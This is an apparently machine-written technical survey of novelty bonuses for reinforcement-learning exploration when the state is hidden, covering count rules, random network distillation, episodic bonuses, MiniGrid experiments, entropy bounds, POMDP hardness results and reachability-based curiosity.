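# Episodic novelty bonuses and exploration when the true state is hidden

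## Sparse rewards, hidden state and novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus is an extra reward that a reinforcement learning agent gives itself for reaching something it has not encountered before. Researchers add such bonuses when a task's own reward comes so rarely that the agent would otherwise have nothing to learn from. The idea is simple when the agent can tell where it is, but often it cannot. For example, a robot's camera may show only one room of a building, and two rooms can look identical even though their doors lead to different things. The agent then has to compute the bonus from a substitute for its true location, such as its current view, the sequence of views so far, or a set of probabilities over where it might be. Researchers disagree about which substitute works best, and some doubt that the choice matters much.

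### Rewards that come too rarely

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes its state in response, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually after multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. One run of the task is an episode. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) distinguishes extrinsic reward, which a designer attaches to the task, from intrinsic reward, such as a novelty bonus, which the agent computes for itself.

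Most algorithms start from nearly random behaviour and build on whatever happens to earn reward. This works when reward is frequent. When the only reward is at a distant goal, every episode that misses the goal returns zero, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. If an agent chooses at random among seven actions, its chance of producing one particular sequence of 20 actions is about one in 8 × 10^16. The odds are better in real tasks because many sequences reach the goal, but Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) warn in *#Exploration* that the amount of experience an agent needs can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

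Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a 3-D maze of nine rooms joined by corridors, where the agent's only reward is 1 for finding a vest. From the farthest room, a perfect player needs about 350 steps, and the episode ends after 2,100. The best-known hard case is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. When Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, most published agents averaged a score close to zero.

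### Hidden state, history and belief

The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that sees the state needs no memory of earlier steps.

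A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process (MDP) in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by adding to an MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought it to s′. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes partial observability to sensors with a short range, which can give the same reading in several states (aliasing), and to noisy sensors, which can give different readings in the same state.

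Aliasing alone can make an agent that reacts only to its current observation perform badly. Spaan's example has two states that look identical. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state with reward r, and the other action leaves it in place with reward −r. The action that moves the agent in one state leaves it in place in the other. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would collect a discounted total of 10. An agent that always takes the same action gets −8 at best, because it succeeds once and then fails at every later step. Choosing at random with equal probability at each step averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and it collects 8 even when its first guess is wrong.

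What such an agent draws on is its history, the sequence of observations and actions since the episode began. The history holds everything the agent has to go on, but it grows with every step. A more compact alternative is the belief, a probability distribution over hidden states that the agent computes from the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief B into a new belief B′:

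B′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) B(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, B)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot stands still in one of two rooms, left or right, and believes each is equally likely. Its sensor reports the correct room 80% of the time, and it now reads "left". Multiplying the probability of that reading in each room by the robot's prior belief gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the left room and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the right. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. Another "left" reading would raise the left room's probability to about 0.94, while a "right" reading would return both probabilities to 0.5.

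An agent's belief can also change while its observations stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells with the goal in the third. The other three cells look alike, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. An agent that starts with equal belief in those three cells, moves east twice and never sees the goal assigns probability 0.736 to the fourth cell, 0.164 to the second and 0.100 to the first. The belief changes because of the agent's actions and the absence of the goal.

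Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has it, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. To compute the belief, the agent must know T and O and store a probability for nearly every state, which is unrealistic in large environments. Deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with neural networks, therefore usually relies on a recurrent network, which carries a vector from step to step and updates it with each observation. This vector is a learned summary of the history and is not guaranteed to keep the information the task requires.

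### The count rule

The oldest novelty bonus simply counts visits. The agent learns from a combined reward r + β × b, where r is the extrinsic reward, b is the bonus and β sets how much the bonus weighs. For a state that the agent has visited N times,

b = 1 / √N

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Researchers still judge the agent on the extrinsic reward alone. The effect on a sparse task is to replace a flat landscape with a sloping one. Places the agent knows well pay next to nothing, places at the edge of its experience pay more, and as the edge itself becomes familiar the payment moves outward.

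Bellemare and colleagues explain that the bonus uses a square root because the agent's uncertainty about a state's rewards and transitions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a bonus of that size rewards the agent for what it has yet to learn there. Citing Kolter and Ng (2009), they add that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N produces too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. These guarantees apply to small problems in which an algorithm can recompute the value of every state before each action. Tang and colleagues point out that in deep reinforcement learning the agent has to reach a new state by chance before the bonus can reward it, and the bonus then changes the policy slowly, so undirected exploration remains necessary at the start.

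Visit counts don't help much when the input is an image. Almost no image comes up twice, so N is nearly always zero and every state looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues let similar images share a count by using a density model, which assigns a probability to each image given the images so far. If the model gives an image probability ρ, and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more, the image's pseudo-count is N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ). If the model is just a table of frequencies and the image made up 3 of the 10 images so far, then ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, and the formula returns exactly 3. With a model that generalises, an image the agent has never seen can still have a positive count if it resembles familiar ones. In 2016, a bonus based on this pseudo-count took an agent through 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames.

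Tang and colleagues tried something cruder the same year. They converted each input into a short binary code with a hash function, which tends to give similar inputs the same code, and counted codes. An agent with hash counts reached the goal on four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards where an agent exploring by random noise never did. Results depended heavily on the choice of code. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 0 with codes computed from raw pixels, the same as with no bonus, and 238 with codes computed from a hand-designed summary of the screen (the pseudo-count agent's figure in their comparison was 3,439). Their set-up also matters for hidden state, because the policy received the last four frames but the counter used only the latest one. Much of the later work also bases actions on a short history and novelty on a single observation.

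### Random network distillation

Counting of any sort is awkward to scale, and two other ingredients have largely taken its place. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced the one that most later methods borrow for measuring novelty. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a vector of numbers, an embedding, that means nothing in particular. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent collects, learning to output the same vector as the target. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

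b(o) = ‖predictor(o) − target(o)‖²

The predictor's error, and so the bonus, is small on observations like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell steadily as the number of examples rose. The error therefore behaves roughly like a visit count that generalises across similar observations.

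RND's meaningless prediction target avoids a problem with earlier bonuses, which often rewarded the agent for errors in predicting its next observation. Such errors are large in unfamiliar places, but also wherever the outcome is random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the thought experiment of an agent that finds a television showing static and never leaves, because no amount of experience makes the next frame predictable. RND's target is a fixed function of the observation, so there is nothing random to predict. An endless supply of new static can still be a problem, because each frame is a new input to the predictor. How much this hurts depends on how well the predictor generalises across frames.

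With this bonus, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* and occasionally finished the level. Agents that received no extrinsic reward still found more than half of the rooms. Later researchers kept RND but tried to fix its weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the method is sensitive to how the random network is initialised, and that the bonus fades over training as the predictor learns to match the target everywhere, including in places the agent has hardly visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with outputs drawn from a normal distribution, which provides statistics for correcting inconsistencies in the bonus.

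### Inverse-dynamics features

The other ingredient is the choice of features used to compute the bonus. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The exact position of each leaf is nearly unpredictable and has no bearing on anything the agent does, yet a bonus computed on raw pixels keeps rewarding the agent for watching. They wanted features that capture only what the agent controls and what can affect it.

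Their method trains a network to embed two consecutive observations as φ(oₜ) and φ(oₜ₊₁) and predict from the pair which action the agent took in between. This requires information about how the agent moved or what it changed, but not about the leaves, so training does not push information about the leaves into the embedding. Features learned this way are called inverse-dynamics features, because the network infers the action from its effect. In the full method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a second network predicts φ(oₜ₊₁) from φ(oₜ) and the action, and the bonus is proportional to its squared error. Later methods often keep the features but drop the prediction-error bonus. For example, E3B, introduced in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), rewards the agent according to how far the current embedding lies from the others in the same episode.

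The filter has a drawback that matters more when the state is hidden. Suppose the colour of a sign at the entrance shows which of two distant doors is the right one. The network can infer that the agent stepped forward whether the sign is red or green, so the side task doesn't train it to encode the colour, even though the agent may need the colour to succeed.

### Lifelong and episodic bonuses

The count rule leaves open which visits N covers. A lifelong bonus compares the current input with everything the agent has met in training; many papers call it "global". Pseudo-counts, hash counts and RND in their original forms are all lifelong. An episodic bonus compares only with the current episode and starts afresh when the next one begins, so a place can be new again every time. (Burda and colleagues use "episodic" in another sense as well, for whether the agent stops adding up future bonuses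 when the game ends. Their bonus is lifelong either way.)

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every episode, whereas a procedurally generated world has a new map each time. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) explains why lifelong novelty misleads in such worlds. An agent that has explored the top-left corner of one map has no reason to avoid the top-left corner of the next, whose contents may be quite different. Yet a lifelong bonus based on position counts shrinks over the first few thousand maps until it is almost zero everywhere, although each new map is unexplored. An episodic bonus rewards the agent for covering the current map, as the task requires. The paper's experiments support this for position counts, with the lifelong bonus failing as the number of different maps rises.

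Episodic bonuses can also fail to make an agent explore across episodes. Henaff and colleagues imagine a fixed world with many corridors, only one of which ends in a reward, and episodes just long enough to walk down one. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent may settle on any of them and walk it in every episode. A lifelong bonus would shrink in that corridor with repeated visits, leading the agent to try another. Late in training, a lifelong bonus under the count rule becomes small, and the agent's objective moves back towards the extrinsic reward. An episodic bonus remains available in every episode throughout training, and it can permanently change which policy scores best. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) note in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* that the standard episodic bonuses lack the mathematical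 form that would rule this out.

### MiniGrid

Most of the experiments on bonuses under hidden state use MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds that *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes as POMDPs by design. Each world is a rectangle of tiles, and each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, door, key, ball or goal. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. By default, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Most of the tasks are procedurally generated, with a different room in each new episode (*Rank the Episodes*, 2021).

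The agent sees a square of 7 × 7 tiles, with itself in the middle of the near edge. For each tile it gets three numbers, 147 in all, which encode the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked. It also receives the direction it is facing and a short text stating the mission, but not its position. Walls block the view by default, according to an *API Reference* for MiniGrid, but a task's designer can let the agent see through them, as Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* does for speed.

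In Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square on the other side. The largest version is 16 × 16, or 256 tiles, of which the agent sees at most 49 at a time. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps earns 0.55. According to the documentation, the sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms. Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* tests memory more, because the agent must fetch an object from behind a locked door, and the key is in another room that the mission text doesn't identify.

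MiniGrid's default view contains no noise, so hidden state comes entirely from the limited field of view, and studying noisy sensors requires adding noise. Two empty rooms of the same size look identical, and a door the agent has just unlocked disappears from its input when the agent turns away. Malegaonkar and colleagues used a MiniGrid task in which the agent must remember an object near the start. They cut the view to 3 × 3 so that the agent has to go and look for the object, which is trivial to observe at 7 × 7.

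### Four views of what to do

When the agent can't observe the state, the formulas above need another input, and researchers differ over what to use. Most commonly, they compute the bonus from the current observation, as RND and E3B do, and leave memory to the policy. But one observation can belong to many hidden states. Some researchers therefore compute novelty on an embedding of the whole history, which lets a familiar view reached by an unfamiliar route still count as new. Others reward the agent for reaching new beliefs, meaning distributions over hidden states. This ties novelty to what the agent has reason to think about the world, but it requires a way to estimate those probabilities. Malegaonkar and colleagues focus on memory instead of the bonus. In their experiments, the same episodic bonus helped some memory architectures greatly and others barely, depending on what the task's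 reward taught the agent to remember. They conclude that exploration exposes the agent to the right information, but the agent needs memory to turn it into reward.

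## Why agents explore poorly when the state is hidden

A novelty bonus guides an agent well when new observations mean new places. When the state is hidden, the agent can receive a familiar observation in a new place or a new observation in a place it has already visited. Hidden state also makes it useful to go and look at something whose value comes later, which a count of visited places doesn't reward. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, and this is a large part of why researchers disagree about what to compute the bonus from.

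### New places that look old

Under aliasing, visiting one state shrinks the observation bonus for every state that looks the same, so the bonus can reach zero while most of the world is still unexplored. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An agent moves one tile forward at each step along a corridor and sees only the colour of the tile it stands on. The tiles alternate between blue and white until about step 1,000, when the corridor ends in a run of blue tiles. The extrinsic reward is always zero.

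RND has only two inputs to learn here. Its predictor soon matches the target on both, so the bonus stays near zero even during the surprising run of blue tiles. A count-based bonus has the same problem. After 1,000 tiles, blue has a count of about 500, so the bonus for the next blue tile is roughly 1/√500, or 0.045, whether or not it breaks the pattern. If the agent counted pairs of tiles instead, "blue then blue" would have a count of zero and get the full bonus. Ramesh and colleagues' method predicts future observations from the history, and its bonus spikes when the pattern breaks.

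Aliasing also harms exploration in a plain room. Suppose all nine cells of a 3 × 3 room give the same observation. Under the count rule, an agent earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√9, about 4.7, whether it visits each cell once or stands in one cell for nine steps. If the agent could see its position, visiting each cell once would earn 9, while standing still would earn 4.7. Resetting the counts at the start of each episode doesn't help, because identical views still share a count within the episode. Such views are common in MiniGrid. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that the corridor cells in one of their MiniGrid tasks look exactly alike.

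### Old places that look new

The opposite error is spurious novelty, in which the observations keep changing although the agent has got nowhere. A television showing static can cause this, and so can a movable camera. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that has to cover unknown terrain to find an injured person. A robot that maximises the variety of its observations can do well by pointing its camera in every direction from one spot. Its designers want it to vary its position, which takes some looking around to avoid getting stuck, but also a lot of moving forward.

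The problem is worse in MiniGrid because the agent can face only four directions. A step forward keeps up to 42 of the 49 tiles in view, shifted by one row, but a turn changes almost the whole view. Ramesh and colleagues note that the errors of a network that predicts observations therefore come mainly from turning. In 2022 they also computed bonuses from a panorama, which joins the views in all four directions and so stays the same when the agent turns. RND then did better on two moderately difficult MiniGrid tasks but still struggled on harder ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turning, because a panorama also shows more of the surroundings, which reduces aliasing.

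*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a related weakness in episodic bonuses that measure how similar an observation is to earlier ones. These bonuses keep rewarding randomness until the episodic memory is varied. Early in exploration the memory holds little, so random or uninformative states earn large bonuses and the agent wastes many samples on them.

### Observation entropy and state entropy

A single equation covers both errors. The entropy of a random quantity X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

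H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let S be the agent's hidden state at a randomly chosen step and X its observation at that step. The state entropy H(S) is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. It is 3 bits for eight equally likely states and 0 if the state never changes. When a task has no reward, researchers often make maximising H(S) the goal of exploration. An agent that cannot see S can measure only the observation entropy H(X). A novelty bonus on observations encourages roughly the same behaviour as maximising H(X), because the bonus is largest for the observations that have occurred least often.

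Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, examine how well H(X) can stand in for H(S). They prove a lower bound that also follows in two lines from the mutual information I(S; X), the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(S; X) = H(X) − H(X|S) = H(S) − H(S|X)

H(S) = H(X) − H(X|S) + H(S|X) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S)

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the observation that remains when the state is known. It measures spurious novelty, meaning variety in the observations that doesn't come from variety in the state, and it raises H(X) relative to H(S). H(S|X) is the uncertainty about the state that remains when the observation is known. It measures aliasing, which lowers H(X) relative to H(S). The inequality holds because entropy is never negative.

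An agent stands still in front of a screen that shows one of 8 images at random at each step. Its position is the state and the image is noise, so the true state entropy is 0. The observation entropy is 3 bits, all of it noise, so H(X|S) is also 3 bits and the bound gives only H(S) ≥ 0.

An agent in a 6 × 6 grid, made up of four 3 × 3 rooms open to one another, has a noiseless sensor that reports only which room it is in. Because the sensor has no noise, H(X|S) = 0 and the bound becomes H(S) ≥ H(X). The agent reaches the maximum observation entropy of 2 bits by dividing its time equally among the rooms. If it does this by circling the four cells where the rooms meet, its state entropy is also 2 bits. If it spends equal time in all 36 cells, its state entropy is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. Observation entropy is the same in both cases, even though state entropy differs by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits,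 which is the uncertainty about which of a room's nine cells the agent occupies.

Noise can also draw an agent away from exploring. Suppose eight cells each show their own fixed image, and a ninth has a screen that shows one of eight other images at random. Observation entropy peaks at 4 bits, when all 16 images appear equally often, which requires the agent to spend half its time at the screen. Its state entropy is then 2.5 bits, because the other 1.5 bits come from the screen's randomness. An agent that divided its time equally among the nine cells would have a state entropy of 3.17 bits.

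Without some knowledge of the sensor, there can be no general guarantee that maximising observation entropy leads to high state entropy. If every state gives the same observation, every policy has an observation entropy of zero, including one that never moves. In 2024, Zamboni and colleagues used small grid worlds to compare agents that maximised observation entropy with an ideal agent that could see the state. With a fairly precise sensor, both reached nearly the same state entropy. With a noisier sensor, the agents still raised their observation entropy but fell well short of the ideal agent's state entropy. In a third world, with one noisy region and one precise region, an agent that knew the sensor's properties and penalised unreliable observations closed part of the gap.

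These results are more encouraging than the corresponding ones for earning reward. Zamboni and colleagues point out that an agent needs only a sensor that doesn't badly distort the distribution of its visits to cover the states, but generally needs observations that help identify the state to earn reward.

### Looking that pays only later

Some actions are worth taking only for what they reveal. One example is reading the sign at the entrance, whose colour shows which of two distant doors is correct. Suppose the agent has walked past without reading it, going back would take four extra steps, and γ is 0.99. If walking straight to the correct door is worth 1, guessing a door is worth 0.50. Going back, reading the sign and using it is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Going back but then forgetting the colour and having to guess is worth 0.48.

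Each trip to the sign slightly lowers the agent's return until it has learned to remember the colour, but it has no colour to remember until it makes those trips. Learning algorithms that improve one behaviour at a time have trouble with this because neither behaviour raises the return without the other.

Novelty bonuses on observations aren't designed to reward such trips. The way back leads through views the agent has just seen, so an episodic bonus gives little reward for it. A lifelong bonus fades once the agent has seen both a red sign and a green one, perhaps within the first few episodes. The agent learns from the trip which door is right this time, and that knowledge isn't a feature of any single image. A bonus can still lead the agent to a cue as a side effect of covering more ground. This happened in a MiniGrid memory task that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, although agents without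 memory still performed at chance.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent must choose between learning a hidden fact at once and interacting with a random display. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, it doesn't get this information, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it learns nothing from the display. It observes the alarm in both modes.

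An agent loses no knowledge by inspecting, because it could generate typical display outputs from the known rule. If it plays instead, no finite silence can rule out a later alarm. Yet every policy that maximises a count bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection. With the display off, nearly all observations carry the same label, and n sightings of one label earn a total bonus of about 2√n. The same number of observations spread evenly over m labels earns about √m times as much, because each label has its own count.

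Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Viteri and colleagues calculated the best policies exactly, so longer training or a better learning algorithm would not remove the problem. In the same example, rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs about the alarm favour inspection at every discount factor in that range.

Training with access to the hidden state can keep an agent from learning to look for information. In expert distillation, a teacher policy learns in a simulator where it can see the true state, and a student policy that receives only observations then learns to imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method is known to fail at encouraging actions whose only purpose is to gather information. In the sign example, a teacher that knows which door is right never walks back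 to read the sign, so the student has no such trip to copy.

### Why the bonus needs the history

At any given moment, a bonus computed from the current observation alone has the same value in every hidden state that gives that observation. Better features can't change this, because the input is identical. RND and E3B also use past observations, but they treat them as an unordered collection and score a single observation against it. To distinguish the second blue tile in a row from any other blue tile, the agent has to score an input that includes the previous tile.

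Any better input to the bonus must therefore be computed from the agent's history. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) defines novelty as a function of the current state and the preceding interaction, and an agent that cannot see the state has to infer from its history which behaviour it has already exhausted.

H(S|history) is never larger than H(S|X), because the history includes the current observation and extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average. In the four-room grid, if the agent knows the map and its starting cell and its moves always succeed, it can work out its exact cell from its moves. This reduces the aliasing term from as much as 3.17 bits to 0. Where each observation can come from only one state, the current observation already identifies the state, so the history adds no information about it.

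Counting whole histories is impractical. With 4 actions, 20 steps allow 4²⁰ action sequences, about 10¹², before counting differences in observations. In 50 million steps, an agent could play 2.5 million episodes of that length and try at most one in 440,000 of these sequences. Within an episode, no history repeats, because each is one step longer than the last, so every step would earn the full bonus wherever the agent went. Zamboni and colleagues note that a policy with a separate entry for each history also needs a number of parameters exponential in the length of the episode.

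Raw histories also increase spurious novelty. If the whole history replaces X in the equation, the aliasing term shrinks, but the noise term grows because many routes lead to the same cell. An agent that makes 20 random moves in the four-room grid produces 40 bits of action history, while its final cell accounts for at most 5.17 bits. At least 34.8 bits therefore describe the route rather than the cell. A bonus based on all 40 bits would repeatedly reward the agent for reaching the same cell by slightly different routes.

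The agent needs a summary that separates histories leading to different states and merges those leading to the same one. A belief can serve as this summary if the agent has a model of the environment. Otherwise the agent has to rely on what a recurrent network has learned to keep.

### The worst case

Even a perfect summary doesn't make every problem practical to solve. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews results showing that computing the best policy is PSPACE-complete even if the agent already knows the functions T and O. This is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard. Besides computing time, an agent that doesn't know T and O needs experience, and in the worst case the amount is exponential, however fast its computer is.

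The standard proof that hidden states can make exploration hard uses a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state. At each step, one of A actions keeps it there, and any other moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The final step gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. Until then, both states give the same observations, so a failed attempt doesn't show the agent which action was wrong. For episodes of H steps, any algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in H to find a near-optimal policy with probability one half, a result Liu and colleagues attribute to earlier work from 2016 and 2020.

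With 4 actions and 20 steps, 19 choices matter, so there are 4¹⁹ (about 2.7 × 10¹¹) possible combinations. If the agent could see when it had left the good state, it could find the correct actions one by one in at most 76 episodes.

Novelty bonuses don't make the lock easier to solve. A bonus on observations gives no guidance, because nothing the agent sees before the last step depends on its actions. A bonus on histories rewards every action sequence the agent hasn't tried, so following it amounts to trying them all. Even the agent's complete history contains no evidence about the state until the episode ends.

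According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), without structural assumptions, the experience an agent needs grows with the space of possible beliefs, which is exponentially large. Theorists have therefore concentrated on narrower classes of POMDP, where the observations may be noisy but contain enough information to recover a compact state at least approximately.

### When learning becomes feasible

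Liu and colleagues propose a condition that rules out locks. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if any two mixtures of hidden states with no state in common lead to measurably different distributions of observations. Formally, the sensor is a matrix with one column for each hidden state, listing the probability of each observation there. The matrix's smallest singular value, which is 0 when the columns are linearly dependent, must be at least some α > 0. For a robot whose sensor identifies one of two rooms correctly 80% of the time, this value is 0.6. At 55% accuracy it is 0.1. At 50% it is 0, and the sensor is as uninformative as the observations in the lock.

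Under this condition, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length and 1/α. The algorithm that achieves this keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In each episode, it picks from these the model with the highest achievable reward, follows that model's best policy, and adds the outcome to the data. This optimism about what it doesn't know leads the agent to explore without a novelty bonus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient, as are all existing algorithms for large classes of POMDP.

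A single observation can't satisfy the condition when there are more hidden states than possible observations, as in the four-room grid with its 36 cells and 4 readings. In that case, Liu and colleagues consider m observations in a row, together with the actions between them. In the grid, an agent that starts in a western room and walks east until its reading changes finds out which column it started in. The number of samples in their guarantee grows with Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions. For some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ samples, which is 262,144 for 4 actions and m = 10. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) constructs further hard cases within the revealing class, using a lock whose state becomes apparent only over two steps.

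Another condition is L-step decodability, which means that the last L observations and actions determine the POMDP's hidden state, as a few frames may do in a video game. Song and colleagues report that learning can still take on the order of Aᴸ samples in the worst case. If the learner sees the hidden states during training, a 2024 algorithm can learn with polynomially many samples and in polynomial time. This is a theoretical reason to train in a simulator, even though the final policy has to work from observations.

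Exact decodability may be too strong an assumption, however. In three simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found that networks kept making errors when predicting the state from observations, especially early in an episode, though they caution that imperfect training could also cause such errors. A weaker assumption, belief contraction, requires only that a belief computed from the last L steps be close to one computed from the whole history. If the observations are also informative enough, a known algorithm learns in time exponential in L but not in the length of the episode. This suggests that a short memory can sometimes be enough for an exploration bonus.

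The most recent result concerns learning the model, which an agent needs to compute beliefs. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, bound the error in any estimate of T and O, up to a relabelling of the hidden states, using how much less probable the estimate makes the data than the true model does. The bound also covers POMDPs with more hidden states than observations, for which they know of no earlier guarantee of recovering the full model from finite data.

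Their basic version, which assumes no more states than observations, requires the policy that collects the data to try every action with at least a minimum probability after every observation and to keep returning to every hidden state. The second condition is hard to meet in a task with sparse rewards, because the agent hasn't yet learned to reach every hidden state.

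## Novelty measured on the current observation

The most common way to handle hidden state is to give the policy a memory but still compute the bonus from the current observation. The agent embeds each observation, compares the embedding with those stored earlier in the episode, and earns a bonus if none of them is close. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, the E3B paper, addresses partial observability in a footnote, giving the agent a recurrent network or several frames at once when the environment hides part of its state. In its experiments on VizDoom, a 3-D shooter that researchers use for maze tasks, the policy was recurrent but the network that produced embeddings for the bonus was not.

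Researchers who take this approach have mostly argued about how to measure the closeness of two views. Candidates include the number of steps between them, the distance between their embeddings, and whether they are identical.

### Steps between views

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) starts from a version of the noisy-TV problem in which an agent in a maze holds the remote control. Each button press shows a random image, but that image is always one step away from the previous one. If the bonus went only to views that take some effort to reach, the agent would get no bonus for changing channels.

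The agent has no map on which to count the steps between two places, so Savinov and colleagues train a network to estimate whether the number is small. One part, E, embeds each observation. Another, C, takes two embeddings and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be near 1 when the two observations are probably within k steps of each other. The training examples are pairs from the agent's own sequence of observations. Pairs at most k steps apart are positive examples, and pairs separated by more than a fixed multiple of k are negative. Training skips the pairs in between to keep the two classes apart. Some negative labels will be wrong, because an agent that wanders in a circle can return near an earlier place many steps later.

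During an episode, the agent runs C on its current embedding and each embedding in its memory, which gives one score per stored view. It then takes the 90th percentile of the scores, F, and receives the bonus

b = α × (β − F)

where α sets the scale. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a view with F = 0.1 earns 0.4 and a view with F = 0.9 costs the agent 0.4. That setting worked well when episodes had a fixed length. When the length can vary, negative bonuses give the agent a reason to end the episode early, and Savinov and colleagues preferred β = 1, which never produces one.

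The agent stores the new embedding only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. If it stored every view, the current view would always be one step away from a stored one, so nothing would ever count as new. Once the memory is full, each new embedding replaces a random old one.

Using the 90th percentile of the scores, rather than the highest, prevents a single mistake by the network from cancelling the bonus. However, it can miss a nearby stored view that the highest score would detect. Suppose the memory holds 100 views and the agent returns to a place that only five of them show. Five high scores are too few to raise the 90th percentile, so the place counts as new again.

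In 2018, Savinov and colleagues tested the bonus in DMLab, a simulator of 3-D mazes, with a new layout and new wall textures in each episode. The agent earned a reward of 10 each time it reached the goal, then restarted somewhere else in the maze. Its policy had no memory. The table gives average scores over 30 runs. The last column covers runs without extrinsic reward, where the score measures how much of the maze the agent covered.

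| Bonus | Goal never in the starting room | Doors that lengthen the route | Area covered without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| Prediction error (ICM) | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside the policy | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Privileged count of map cells | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

The ICM agent covered less ground than an agent with no bonus because it learned to fire its weapon until the ammunition ran out, which kept changing its view in unpredictable ways. Without the fire action it still covered 87, compared with 217 for no bonus, and it seemed to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The reachability bonus gives little reward for firing, since the view after a shot is one step from the view before.

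The privileged count, which rewards the agent for each new cell of the true map, scored highest on all three of these tasks. But on a task where the agent must collect good objects and avoid bad ones, it scored 8.97, compared with 9.41 for no bonus, because the agent sometimes ran around when it should have been collecting.

### Neighbours among controllable features

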